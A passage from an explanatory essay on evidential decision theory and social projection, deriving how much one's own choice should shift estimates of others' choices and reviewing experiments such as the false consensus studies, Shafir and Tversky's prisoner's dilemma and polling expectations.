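| 1,000 | 1/1,003, or just under 0.001 |

Krueger and Clement give an intermediate case. A person who has seen 19 people cooperate should expect the next one to cooperate with probability 21/22 if she cooperates too and 20/22 if she doesn't, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. Data on other people only partly screens off her own choice, so that choice always shifts her estimate a little. After a thousand observations, the shift is slightly smaller than the 0.001 that Lewis's prisoner needs.

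The same result can be written without assuming a Beta distribution. Let p be the share of cooperators that she expects and s the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it, roughly how far off she thinks she could easily be. The chance that she and a stranger both cooperate is the average of x², which equals p² + s². Dividing by p gives the chance that he cooperates given that she does, p + s²/p. The corresponding chance given that she defects is p − s²/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other leaves:

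C = s²/(p(1 − p))

For the uniform prior, s² is 1/12 and p is 1/2, so C is again 1/3. The trusting and distrustful towns of the tickle defence had 74 and 26 per cent cooperators, so s was 0.24 and C is again 0.23. Because s is squared, halving the uncertainty s cuts C to a quarter. Krueger and Clement describe a person drawing from an urn that is equally likely to be 60 per cent or 40 per cent blue. Drawing a blue chip raises the probability that the urn is mostly blue from 0.5 to 0.6. But s is only 0.1, so C is 0.04, and the chance that another chip is blue rises only from 0.5 to 0.52.

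Medical statisticians call this ratio the intra-cluster correlation when they study patients who share a clinic or people who share a village. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* defines it as the variance of the cluster averages divided by the total variance. Published figures need care as a source for C. According to *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, some software reports a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes on a hidden, continuous scale, which is not the correlation between two patients' actual outcomes. Even the right figure applies to an outsider who doesn't know which village she is looking at. Someone who lives there is less uncertain, so her s is smaller.

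In the invented count of a hundred pairs from one town, 60 per cent of people cooperated and C was 0.25. Those two numbers determine a Beta distribution with a + b = 3. A chooser with that C knows about as much as someone who started with a uniform prior and watched one other person play.

### What else lowers C, and what keeps it up

A person's own record is also evidence of what others do, but it counts as only one person's, however long it is. Someone who has always returned excess change therefore learns little about others by returning it again, because she has already counted herself. The same is true of her motives, as far as she knows them.

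Being untypical also lowers C. Suppose a woman has a chance t of deciding as her neighbours do, and that otherwise her choice is unrelated to theirs. Suppose too that she is equally likely to cooperate in either case. Her C is then t times what it would be if she were certain to decide as they do. If she began with the uniform prior and thinks t is one half, her C falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

Most people can't tell in advance which of their choices are unusual, and Krueger and Clement show why assuming that others share their choices is still a good bet for them. They imagine four film actors, two liked by 70 per cent of filmgoers and two by only 30 per cent. Even if a filmgoer's opinion of one actor has no bearing on her opinion of another, about 65 per cent of filmgoers will have tastes that tend to match the actors' popularity, and only 8 per cent will have tastes that tend to run against it.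 The rest learn nothing either way. But someone with good reason to think she is among the 8 per cent should predict that others' tastes are the opposite of hers. Dawes mentions a real example from a 1987 paper by Hoch, in which business students' answers to a consumer survey were negatively related to consumers' answers.

C stays high when experience doesn't help much in predicting what others will do. Krueger and colleagues think the argument for projection is strongest when people have little information, as in an anonymous dilemma played once. Probably few of the Stanford students had ever seen anyone decide whether to wear a "Repent" sign. They knew a lot about their classmates, but little that would help them predict this choice.

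A familiar choice can become unfamiliar overnight. Suppose a voter knows from many past elections that about 60 per cent of her party's supporters turn out. The evening before the vote, a scandal breaks that could easily move the figure by five points in either direction. With s at 0.05, her C is 0.0025/0.24, or about 0.01. The old figures cannot bring it any lower, however many of them she has, because they all come from before the scandal. If a pollster then managed to question a thousand supporters overnight, and they answered truthfully, s would fall to about 0.015 and her C to about 0.001. Until somebody does that, her own reaction is one of the few measurements available to her. (These figures are invented, and a voter who notices her disgust before she decides has already taken much of the measurement.)

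### Adding up over many people

If C is 0.001, her own choice should barely change her estimate of what any one stranger will do, but the same small shift applies to every stranger whose choice she hasn't seen. With N such strangers, she expects N × P(other cooperates, given that she cooperates) cooperators if she cooperates, and N × P(other cooperates, given that she defects) if she defects. The difference is N × C. This is exact whether or not the strangers' choices are connected, because expected numbers add up either way.

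If a person has seen a poll of 1,000 people and doesn't know the choices of a million others in her population, N × C is a million divided by 1,003, or about 997 extra cooperators. The total grows with the population even if C stays the same. A larger poll reduces the total, but not necessarily to near zero. If the poll covers one person in a hundred, the total stays close to 100 whether the population is a million or fifty million.

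The extra 997 cooperators are an average, and the difference would be too small to notice in practice. If the poll was evenly split, her estimate of how many of the million will cooperate has a standard deviation of nearly 16,000. Her own decision shifts that estimate by about a sixteenth of a standard deviation. Evidential theorists still count all 997, because they weigh acts by their expected results.

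All these formulas assume that people are interchangeable, which statisticians call exchangeability. The chooser must think that the probability of a set of choices depends only on how many people make each choice, not on who they are, herself included. In a large population this rules out a negative C, because s² cannot be below zero. The worry that her cooperation might be a sign of more deaths therefore arises only if she differs from the others in a relevant way, as Hoch's business students did.

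If people are not interchangeable, a voter has to add up a separate C for each of them, and some may be zero or negative. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a voter who has little idea how many conscientious people will vote this time. She takes her own decision as a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Her reference class, the people whose decisions she thinks are correlated with her own, is therefore only part of the electorate.

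A narrower reference class contains fewer people, but a general poll also covers fewer of them, so C is higher for each of them. The following figures, again invented, show how far the two effects cancel out. A woman in a population of a million has seen a poll of 1,000 people. She began with a uniform prior about people like her, and she can learn nothing about them from the choices of people unlike her.

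| People like her | Of whom in the poll | C | Expected extra cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 997 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.077 | about 769 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | about 250 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.33 | about 33 |

Shrinking the class from everyone to one person in a hundred reduces her total by less than a quarter. Below that, the total falls quickly, because almost nobody in the poll still belongs to the class and C cannot rise much further. Real groups are rarely so separate. If conscientious people and everyone else respond to the same news, she can learn something about her own group from the rest of the poll, which lowers her C there, and her choice becomes weak evidence about people outside the group.

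## Experiments on whether people treat their own choice as evidence

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do, and whether this changes how they choose. Surveys alone can't show this. Cooperators usually expect more cooperation from others than defectors do, but people may be projecting their choice onto others or choosing based on what they already expected. Some may also defect and then say that everyone else would have done the same. Experimenters therefore try to vary how much a choice indicates about other people while keeping its consequences the same.

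### Cold water and healthy hearts

Calvinists believed that God had chosen at the beginning of time who would be saved, and that good works could not change his choice. But they saw piety and hard work as signs of having been chosen, and the sociologist Max Weber thought that millions of people worked hard to see those signs in themselves. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) gives this as an example of acting to get evidence of a good outcome rather than to cause it, and describes an experiment designed to produce similar behaviour in students.

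Thirty-eight undergraduates each held a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. The experimenters then told them that people are born with one of two types of heart, one of which leads to more illness and an earlier death. They told half the students that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it for less time. All the students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the test. Students who thought endurance was a good sign tended to last longer than before, while the others tended to give up sooner. Neither practice nor tiredness can explain the change, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

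Holding an arm in cold water doesn't improve anyone's heart, and even an evidential theorist would see no point in holding on longer if she knew why she was doing it. The medical story linked heart health to how long people last when they stop at their natural limit. A student who deliberately holds on for another ten seconds learns only that she wanted good news, which she already knew. By the tickle defence, then, holding on longer could reassure only students who didn't notice they were doing it.

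Mele (1998) reports in *Real Self-Deception* that most of the students denied having tried to change their time. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of these students also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele doubts that they held both beliefs. A student who wants a healthy heart, and thinks a longer time would be a sign of one, may hold on without believing at any level that she is doing so on purpose. On either account, the students did not reason openly from their choice to a conclusion, which is what Hofstadter had hoped his friends would do.

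A later set of experiments supports the idea that people have to overlook their own effort to treat its result as evidence. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people to track dots on a screen as fast as they could. They told some participants that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants shifted their speed towards the flattering result only when the feedback described their performance in vague terms. Precise figures made it harder for them to treat a deliberate change as something they had merely observed.

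Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, treat such behaviour as a purchase of good news. In their model, a person adds two kinds of value together:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × (value of what the act reveals about oneself)

The weight λ measures how much she cares about the news. In the cold-water test, the outcome is a painful arm and the news is that her heart is probably sound. Her relief at the news is an effect of her action, so a causal theorist can count it too. Someone could similarly vote because she likes evidence that she is a good citizen, even if she learns nothing about whether others are voting. The cold-water test therefore can't show that people treat their choices as evidence about anyone else.

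### The election in Delta

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment did concern other people. They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine that they supported Party A in a country called Delta. An anonymous summary, Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, gives the details. Party A and its rival each had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were unaligned. One group read that the unaligned voters would decide the election, because supporters of the two parties would turn out at equal rates. The other read that the unaligned voters would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win.

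Under both theories, a student's ballot would add one vote to Party A's total. But her decision to vote would be good news about the result only if party supporters decided the election, because her decision would then be a sign that people like her were turning out. Students who had read that theory were more likely to say they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

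The word "illusion" fits students who thought they could cause other people to vote, but not a student who voted because her choice was good news and who knew that it had no influence, since she would be following evidential theory. Answers to a question about whether one's decision would "affect" others may well come from both kinds of student.

The Wikisum author objects that people may not do in a real election what they say they would do in an imaginary one. The two stories may also produce different answers because of loyalty. A student who reads that the outcome depends on whether her own side votes may feel that staying home would let her side down. She would then be readier to vote even if she drew no conclusion about what other supporters were doing.

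### Voting in the morning or the evening

In *Two Egocentric Sources of the Decision to Vote*, Acevedo and Krueger (2004) tried to separate treating one's own vote as evidence from imagining that it has influence. In Study 1, 110 students rated how likely a good election result was if they voted and if they abstained. On nine-point scales, their ratings averaged 5.06 for voting and 4.48 for abstaining. The pattern was the same for morning and evening voters.

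The time of day matters because a vote can only influence people who haven't voted yet. Someone who votes at eight in the morning could imagine that her vote will somehow bring out millions of others during the day, but by the last hour of polling, nearly everyone who is going to vote has done so. If the students had believed in such a magical effect, their ratings should have depended less on their own vote in the evening than in the morning. If they treated their vote only as evidence, the time shouldn't have mattered, because an evening vote indicates what similar people have already done just as well as a morning vote indicates what they will do. The result therefore counts against belief in magical causation, although a study of 110 students could have missed a modest difference.

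Fifty-four per cent of the students did not project at all. If they gave equal ratings for voting and abstaining, the average gap of 0.58 points across the whole group came entirely from the other 46 per cent, whose ratings differed by about 1.3 points on average.

The link to students' intentions was also weak. Those who expected a better result if they voted were more likely to intend to vote, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in their intentions. With 110 students, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about 0.36. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, because a student who already intended to vote might exaggerate how much better the result would be to justify voting.

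### When a player knows the other's move

Telling a player in a prisoner's dilemma what the other player has done removes the evidential value of her own choice. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play a series of games without learning the results. They told players the other player's move before some games but not others. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) gives the rates of cooperation.

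| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other defected | 3% |
| The other cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

These figures conflict with the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, a person who would make the same choice whichever of two facts were true should also make that choice when she doesn't know which is true. If uninformed players had weighed the two possibilities and acted as they did when informed, between 3 and 16 per cent of them would have cooperated. Instead, some people who would have defected against a cooperator and against a defector cooperated when they didn't know which they faced.

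Evidential theory can defend them, because a player's own choice is evidence only while she doesn't know the other's move. In one of Shafir and Tversky's games, two cooperators earned 75 points each and two defectors 30 each, while a lone defector earned 85 and a lone cooperator 25. With p and q as before, a player can expect:

from cooperating: 25 + 50 × p

from defecting: 30 + 55 × q

Evidential theory therefore favours cooperating if C is above 0.1 + 0.1 × q, which is at most 0.2. Someone who starts with a uniform prior has a C of 0.33, so they should cooperate.

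Shafir and Tversky offered a less charitable explanation, that people who face uncertainty often fail to work through each possibility in turn. A player who worked through them would see that she earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but one who doesn't may notice only that two cooperators do better than two defectors. Shafir and Tversky also proposed that people engage in quasi-magical thinking, acting as if their choice could influence the other player without really believing that it can. Evidential reasoning would lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the three cooperation rates which of these explains a player's choice.

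Explanations in which players don't treat their own choice as evidence can also fit the results. The model in *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* averages the cooperation rates of players who knew the other's choice, which gives about 10 per cent, and then adds 25 points for the appeal of cooperating under uncertainty. The total of 35 per cent is close to the observed 37, but a good fit to one number is weak support. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) questions whether the rate for players who didn't know the other's choice had to lie between the two rates for those who did. That follows only if a player who expects the other to cooperate acts as she would if she were certain of it. People who hope for cooperation may well behave differently from people who can safely exploit it.

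Later experiments have found effects of very different sizes. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009) collected three, and in each of them players cooperated most when they did not know the other's move. Cooperation was then 2 to 18 percentage points higher than when players knew the other had cooperated, compared with 21 points in the original experiment. The smallest difference came from an experiment by the economist Rachel Croson, in which about 68 per cent of players cooperated with a known cooperator and about 70 per cent cooperated when they did not know the other's move. *QuLBIT* (2020) also cites work by Hristova and Grinberg among the experiments in which people violated the principle.

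The original pattern has nevertheless become a standard description of how people behave. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses it as a target for language models that simulate human participants. In one task, a player can pay to see the other's move before choosing. Croson's figures suggest that a good simulation of some groups would hardly show the reversal.

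### When the other player has yet to choose

A player can know whether the other player has already chosen without knowing what he chose. This allows the same kind of test as morning and evening voting. One stranger's choice is equally good evidence of the other's regardless of who chooses first, but a player who feels that she can influence the other should cooperate more if he hasn't chosen yet.

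In *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998) found that players cooperated more when the other player had yet to move than when he had already made a move they couldn't see. Evidential reasoning alone does not predict this difference, which the researchers attributed to an illusion of control.

The voting study and this one seem to disagree about whether people imagine that they influence others, but Acevedo and Krueger's timing result came from ratings of how likely an outcome was, while Morris and colleagues observed choices. Someone may act on a vague feeling of influence that she would reject if asked about it, which is roughly what Shafir and Tversky meant by quasi-magical thinking. People may also have that feeling more easily about one partner than about millions of voters.

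Acevedo and Krueger studied the question again in 2005, using prisoner's dilemmas with human and nonhuman partners. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, report that people used evidential reasoning with other humans but not with nonhuman partners. Social projection would explain this, because people have little reason to think that a machine shares their inclinations. A belief that their choices had some general power over events would explain it less well, because it is hard to see why players would think that power excluded machines. But players may also have treated the two differently because they cared more about what happened to a human partner.

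### Projection as a cause of cooperation

Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) proposed in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* that projection is a main reason people cooperate. On their theory, an undecided player considers each option in turn and assumes the other player will probably choose the same one. She then picks the option with the higher expected earnings, so she can cooperate even if she is entirely selfish.

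Suppose she thinks the chance of a match is m, whichever option she takes. Let G be the difference between what each player earns if both cooperate and if both defect, and let H be the difference between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's. If the players match, she is better off by G for having cooperated. If they don't, she is worse off by H. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when:

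m × G > (1 − m) × H, or m > H/(G + H)

| Game | G | H | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 each | $10 | $30 | 0.75 |
| Shafir and Tversky's points | 45 | 60 | 0.57 |
| Lewis's prisoners | $999,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.5005 |

The theory thus predicts more cooperation from people who project strongly, and more cooperation in games where G is large compared with H. People do cooperate more in such games, but kindness would produce the same pattern.

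Dhami and al-Nowaihi model this reasoning with game theory. In their evidential games, a projection function links each action a player might take to a belief about what the others will do. An evidential equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player does as well as possible according to the beliefs that go with her own action. Those beliefs may be wrong, but if everyone's are right, the equilibrium is called consistent. For a player who reasons causally, the projection function gives the same belief whatever she does. When all players reason that way, a consistent evidential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only her own choice.

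Suppose two players in the $10 game are each certain that the other will match them. Both compare $20 with $10 and cooperate. Their beliefs turn out to be right, so the equilibrium is consistent. If one of them instead meets a selfish causal reasoner, she cooperates and gets nothing, while he gets $30. This is still an evidential equilibrium, because she made the best choice given her mistaken belief. Dhami and al-Nowaihi call evidential reasoning a heuristic or bias and don't recommend it as a rational way to play.

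They argue that real populations contain both evidential and causal reasoners, and cite as support the high rates of cooperation in experiments, typically about 50 per cent. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, 55 per cent of contestants cooperated for stakes above £500 and 74 per cent for smaller ones. The show is an imperfect example, because contestants talk to each other first, and a contestant whose opponent tries to steal the money gets nothing whatever she does. More generally, an overall rate of cooperation is poor evidence for the model, because it can match any rate if the share of evidential reasoners can be anything from none to all.

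Daley and Sadowski (2017) ask when people's choices across many different prisoner's dilemmas fit a simple pattern. In their model of magical thinking, a player acts as if her own cooperation makes the other's more likely by some amount. That amount is in effect the C she acts on. The model describes her behaviour and doesn't require her to believe in magic. It also applies to games in which players all do best by settling on the same option. It predicts that groups whose members cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas will be better at reaching that outcome.

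### Returning expected cooperation

Many people want to cooperate if the other player does and to defect if he doesn't. Economists call them conditional cooperators. If such a person expects her partner to cooperate, she has a reason to cooperate even if she doesn't treat her own choice as evidence of his, because she prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of him.

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested whether people give more when others give more. In groups of four, 44 students each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid each group member 0.4 tokens. The students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Since the others' contribution was fixed for each answer, the students could not be guessing it from their own choice. About half gave more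 when the others gave more, and about 30 per cent gave nothing at any level.

Conditional cooperation explains some prisoner's dilemma results much better than others. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 37 per cent of players cooperated when they didn't know their partner's choice, but only 16 per cent did when they knew their partner had cooperated. A wish to return cooperation can't easily explain this, because it should have made players at least as likely to cooperate when they were certain their partner had. In Croson's experiment, where the rates were 68 and 70 per cent, conditional cooperation can explain the results almost entirely without projection, provided that uninformed players were confident their partners would cooperate.

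Simple pleasure in cooperating doesn't explain Shafir and Tversky's figures either. If some players had enjoyed cooperating enough to make up for the lower payoff, they would have cooperated just as much after hearing that the other player had defected, but hardly anyone cooperated in that case.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that concern for fairness is too weak to sustain cooperation. They use Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which a person loses some satisfaction for each dollar she is behind someone else, and an amount β for each dollar she is ahead. Suppose that two cooperators earn $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector earns $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. They calculate that a player will return cooperation only if her β is above 0.67, and cite estimates that β is 0.6 for 40 per cent of people and zero for the rest.

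But their calculation includes the player among the people with whom she compares herself, which halves the weight of her lead. Fehr and Schmidt's original formula compares her only with others, so she loses $3 × β by exploiting a cooperator and prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.33. By the same estimates, 40 per cent of people would cooperate if they were sure that the other player would. They would need to be fairly confident, though. A player with a β of 0.6 who dislikes being behind just as much should cooperate only if she thinks the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 0.78.

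Such players respond to anything that raises their expectations. Dhami and al-Nowaihi mention that cooperation rises from about 50 to 60 per cent when experimenters give the game a friendly name, such as "cooperative game". The name doesn't change the payoffs or how similar the players are. It may well change what each player expects of the other, though it could also suggest how they ought to behave.

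How much people project may depend on the situation. Claudia Toma and Karl-Andrew Woltin made this point in a commentary on the theory of Krueger and his colleagues, drawing attention to people's motives and the context of the game. In an earlier study with Vincent Yzerbyt and Olivier Corneille, Toma had found that people who expected to cooperate with someone projected their own characteristics onto that person more than people who expected to compete did. If intending to cooperate makes people see others as more like themselves, then a correlation between projection and cooperation does not show that projection came first.

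Defectors have their own motive to assume that others act as they do, because a player who has just kept the money will feel better about it if she thinks her partner kept his too. Asking players to predict their partners' choices before making their own makes this self-justification less likely, but a player may already have decided by then.

Projection and conditional cooperation can also work together. A player who feels like cooperating may take that feeling as a sign that her partner feels the same, and then cooperate because she wants to reciprocate the cooperation she expects. If she starts from a uniform prior, the feeling raises her estimate only to 0.67. The fair-minded player who needs 0.78 would therefore need another reason for confidence, perhaps the name of the game or her experience of similar people. As in the tickle defence, a player who reasons this way uses her inclination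 as evidence rather than her act, so she can cooperate for entirely causal reasons.

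## Tests of how accurately people predict others from themselves

A player who infers her partner's inclination from her own will do badly if the inference is wrong. Psychologists have known since at least 1931 that people expect others to resemble them, but most of their studies only compare people's estimates with one another. To find out whether this projection makes predictions better or worse, researchers also have to know what the others really did or thought.

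### The sandwich boards

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to wear a sign, which read "Repent" for some and "Eat at Joe's" for others. The students decided in private, and those who refused still got their course credit.

| Sign | Share who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
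| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

Averaged over the two signs, students who agreed to wear one estimated that 62 per cent of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. (Some retellings give the second figure as 29.) The false consensus effect appeared with both signs, but the students who agreed to advertise Joe's underestimated how many people shared their choice. The estimates of those who refused were off by about 27 points with either sign.

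The size of the gap varied widely by topic. In another of the 1977 studies, 80 students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of the points, students who fit a description thought it was more common than students who didn't. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade thought 63 per cent of students agreed with them, while those who didn't expect it thought only 35 per cent of students did. But weekly tennis players estimated that 33 per cent of students played weekly, and everyone else estimated 30 per cent. One likely reason is that students can see who plays tennis, so they rely less on their own habits when they estimate.

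Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies in 1985 and found a moderate effect, according to Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári in *False Consensus Effect*. It tended to be smaller when people judged many items or a very broad population, or gave their own answer before estimating other people's. The order of the questions may not always matter, since Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt found the effect in a game about trusting a stranger with money and saw no difference between the two orders. The replication project *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) also reproduced Ross and colleagues' result.

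As Dawes pointed out, none of this shows that anybody reasoned badly, because people who chose differently have different evidence. A gap can exist even when people as a group know the true figures very well. The research blog Data Colada describes a survey in which, for every grocery product, buyers thought it more popular than non-buyers did. Yet the averages of everyone's estimates correlated 0.95 with the true figures.

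### Checking the estimates against the truth

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. He then worked out how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes, alongside whatever else they knew. Sixty-five per cent would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight.

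The results behind that figure differed greatly between targets. Of the people predicting consumers, 63 per cent projected too much, compared with 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students and 24 per cent of those predicting a spouse. If Hoch had asked only about consumers, he would have found that most people should rely on themselves less.

Some participants overestimated how much others agreed with them, but would still have predicted more accurately by giving their own attitudes more weight, because they used their other information so poorly. A student who relies on a vague stereotype of her classmates may do worse than one who relies only on her own attitudes, even if the second student exaggerates how similar her classmates are to her. But Hoch could calculate the ideal weights only because he had the answers, so his results show how much accuracy people missed, but not that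 they should have known better.

Krueger and Clement's example of four film actors also shows that the right amount of projection can help and too much can cancel the benefit. Suppose a filmgoer likes actors A, B and C but not D. The last row of the table, for someone who ignores her own tastes, is an addition to their example.

| | A | B | C | D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share who like the actor | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 | |
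| Strong projection | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 points |
| Mild projection | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 15 points |
| No projection | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 points |

Strong and mild projection produce the same ranking of the actors, which is better than no ranking. But the strong projector's prediction for C is so inaccurate that it cancels all the accuracy she gained on the other actors.

Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later had them estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. The students' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. The students' slight accuracy therefore came from their own answers.

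They still projected too much. A student's own answers had an average correlation of 0.18 with the true percentages, which had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If she agreed with roughly half the statements, the ones she agreed with were on average about 6 points more popular than the rest:

0.18 × 16 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 6 points

This makes C about 0.06 for a student who knows nothing else about a statement, far below the 0.33 implied by a uniform prior. Students who received no help gave estimates about 13 points higher if they agreed with a statement than if they didn't, roughly twice the gap that the data justified.

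Their estimates were also too scattered. Students who weren't shown the true percentages were wrong by an average of 22 points, whereas answering "50 per cent" every time would have given an average error of about 14. Krueger and Clement had left out statements with very high or very low agreement, which made 50 a safer guess than usual. Some students read an explanation of the bias before they began, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some got both. Seeing the true percentages cut the average error to about 19 points, but neither the explanation nor the feedback significantly narrowed the gap between the estimates of students who agreed with a statement and those who didn't.

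### One's own answer against other people's

Krueger and Clement tested whether people give their own answer more weight than a stranger's, which comparing estimates with the truth doesn't show. They told 97 students how another student, supposedly chosen at random, had responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The students then estimated how many people would agree with it.

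| | Other student agreed | Other student disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed | 71% | 59% |
| Participant disagreed | 47% | 40% |

The estimates of 59 and 47 per cent both came from people who knew of one person who agreed and one who didn't, so they would have been the same if participants had given their own answer and the other student's equal weight. Overall, a participant's own answer moved the estimate by 21 points and the other student's by less than 10. Participants expected the other student to project about as much as they had themselves, but they didn't correct their own estimates.

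In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich boards and imagined meeting first one, then three, and finally twenty of the Stanford participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. After twenty, someone who began with a uniform prior should expect at least 91 per cent of students to agree, whatever their own choice. But students who would have worn the sign estimated 67 per cent, and those who would have refused estimated 52 per cent. This 15-point gap was larger than the roughly 4 points justified by their own choices, but the students made a larger error by giving too little weight to the choices of the twenty participants.

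People also made this mistake about objects. Another 97 students imagined drawing from Krueger and Clement's urn of red and blue chips. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, when the correct estimate was 67 per cent. Most people therefore seem to ignore a single observation unless it is about themselves.

Krueger and Clement blame egocentrism, a habit of treating oneself as a better guide than anyone else. Another possible reason is that a person's choice reflects how she pictures the situation. Someone who imagines her friends jeering at the "Repent" sign will refuse to wear it, and hearing that a stranger agreed to wear it doesn't change what she imagines. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this explanation, as it found larger effects for questions that left more room for interpretation.

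The students in these experiments also had nothing to gain from being right, and most of the other people were imaginary. Engelmann and Strobel (2001) changed both conditions in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*. Groups of sixteen people made a series of real choices, such as whether to take their payment at once or wait a month for 10 per cent more. In half the rounds, participants saw what four randomly selected members of their group had chosen. They then estimated the choices of the other eleven and earned money for accuracy. Participants used their own choice as evidence, but gave it less weight than the choices they had been shown.

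In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) then made the information harder to find. They divided 128 students into groups of four and gave each student €10. Any member could order a lottery, which took €2 from everyone in the group and paid €10 to one of them at random. Each student then estimated how many of the twelve people in three other groups had ordered a lottery, and won €15 if the estimate was exactly right.

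Some students learned how many lotteries their own group had ordered. Others saw only their own payoff, but could easily work out the number from it. For example, a student who ended up with €16 must have been in a group that ordered two, because no other number gives a payoff ending in 6. In both cases, all four members of a group could know the same four choices. If they weighted those choices equally, members who had ordered a lottery should not have given higher estimates than members who hadn't.

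Engelmann and Strobel made this comparison in every group whose members had chosen differently. When students were told the number, those who had ordered a lottery gave the higher average estimate in one of nine groups and the lower one in seven. When students had to work the number out from their payoff, those who had ordered a lottery gave the higher average estimate in all ten groups. The reward was the same in both cases, so money alone doesn't stop people from giving their own choice too much weight. Most students who saw only their payoff probably never thought of using it, since they spent less time on their estimates than the others.

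This suggests that people predict others from themselves when other evidence takes effort to find, not because they think themselves special. It doesn't fully explain Krueger and Clement's results, because their students had the other answers in front of them. But those students were unpaid, and many were imagining the other people.

Removing the bias didn't make the estimates more accurate. Six of the 48 students who were told the number guessed exactly right, compared with ten of the 48 who had to work it out, and their average error was slightly larger (3.1 people against 2.7). The differences are small and could be chance. Engelmann and Strobel suspect that students who were told the number relied on it too heavily for a sample of only four people.

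### Elections with public polls

Before an election, voters can learn from news reports how thousands of other people intend to vote, so they don't need to work it out themselves. For *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, Delavande and Manski (2011) asked members of an American internet panel how likely they were to vote for each candidate and how likely each candidate was to win. The table compares people who were certain that, if they voted, they would vote for the Democrat with people who were certain they would not.

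| Election | Democrat's chance of winning, according to opponents | According to supporters |
|---|---|---|
| President, September 2008 | 40% | 65% |
| Governors of twelve states, September 2010 | 32% | 63% |

The pattern held for men and women, for white and non-white voters, and at every level of education. By the end of October 2008, as the polls moved towards Barack Obama, both sides gave him a better chance of winning. But the median estimate rose from 60 to 80 per cent among his committed supporters and only from 45 to 50 per cent among his committed opponents, so the gap doubled.

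A voter's own preference can justify only a small part of such a gap. Suppose that a race looks even, and let x be the share of people who will vote for candidate A. Let m be the average distance between x and one half, taken over all the results that a voter thinks possible. If she counts her own vote as one random draw from the electorate, then:

P(A wins, given that she votes for A) = 1/2 + m

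P(A wins, given that she votes for B) = 1/2 − m

The two sides should therefore differ by 2 × m. If voters think a candidate's share could easily be 3 points above or below one half, the gap should be about 6 points. To justify a gap of 25 points, they would have to expect the share to be 12.5 points from one half on average, a landslide for one side or the other. Voters who followed the polls had no reason to be that unsure about a race that looked even.

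The surveys don't show that people were projecting from their own vote. Supporters may have expected their candidate to win because they wanted it, or because their friends and neighbours voted as they did. Some people may also have moved towards the candidate they expected to win. Delavande and Manski followed the same people over several weeks and found that when someone became 10 points more likely to vote Democratic, her estimate of the Democrat's chance of winning also rose by 2 or 3 points. That result fits all of these explanations, and the two economists don't choose between them.

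They also found that, among people whose preferences were equally strong, those who expected their candidate to win were not consistently more or less likely to vote. But misjudging public opinion may affect how people see politics. In 2025 research described by Zubrod and colleagues, Steiner and colleagues found that people who overestimated how many others shared their political preferences were more likely to hold populist attitudes and distrust political elites.

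### When one's own choice is a good guide

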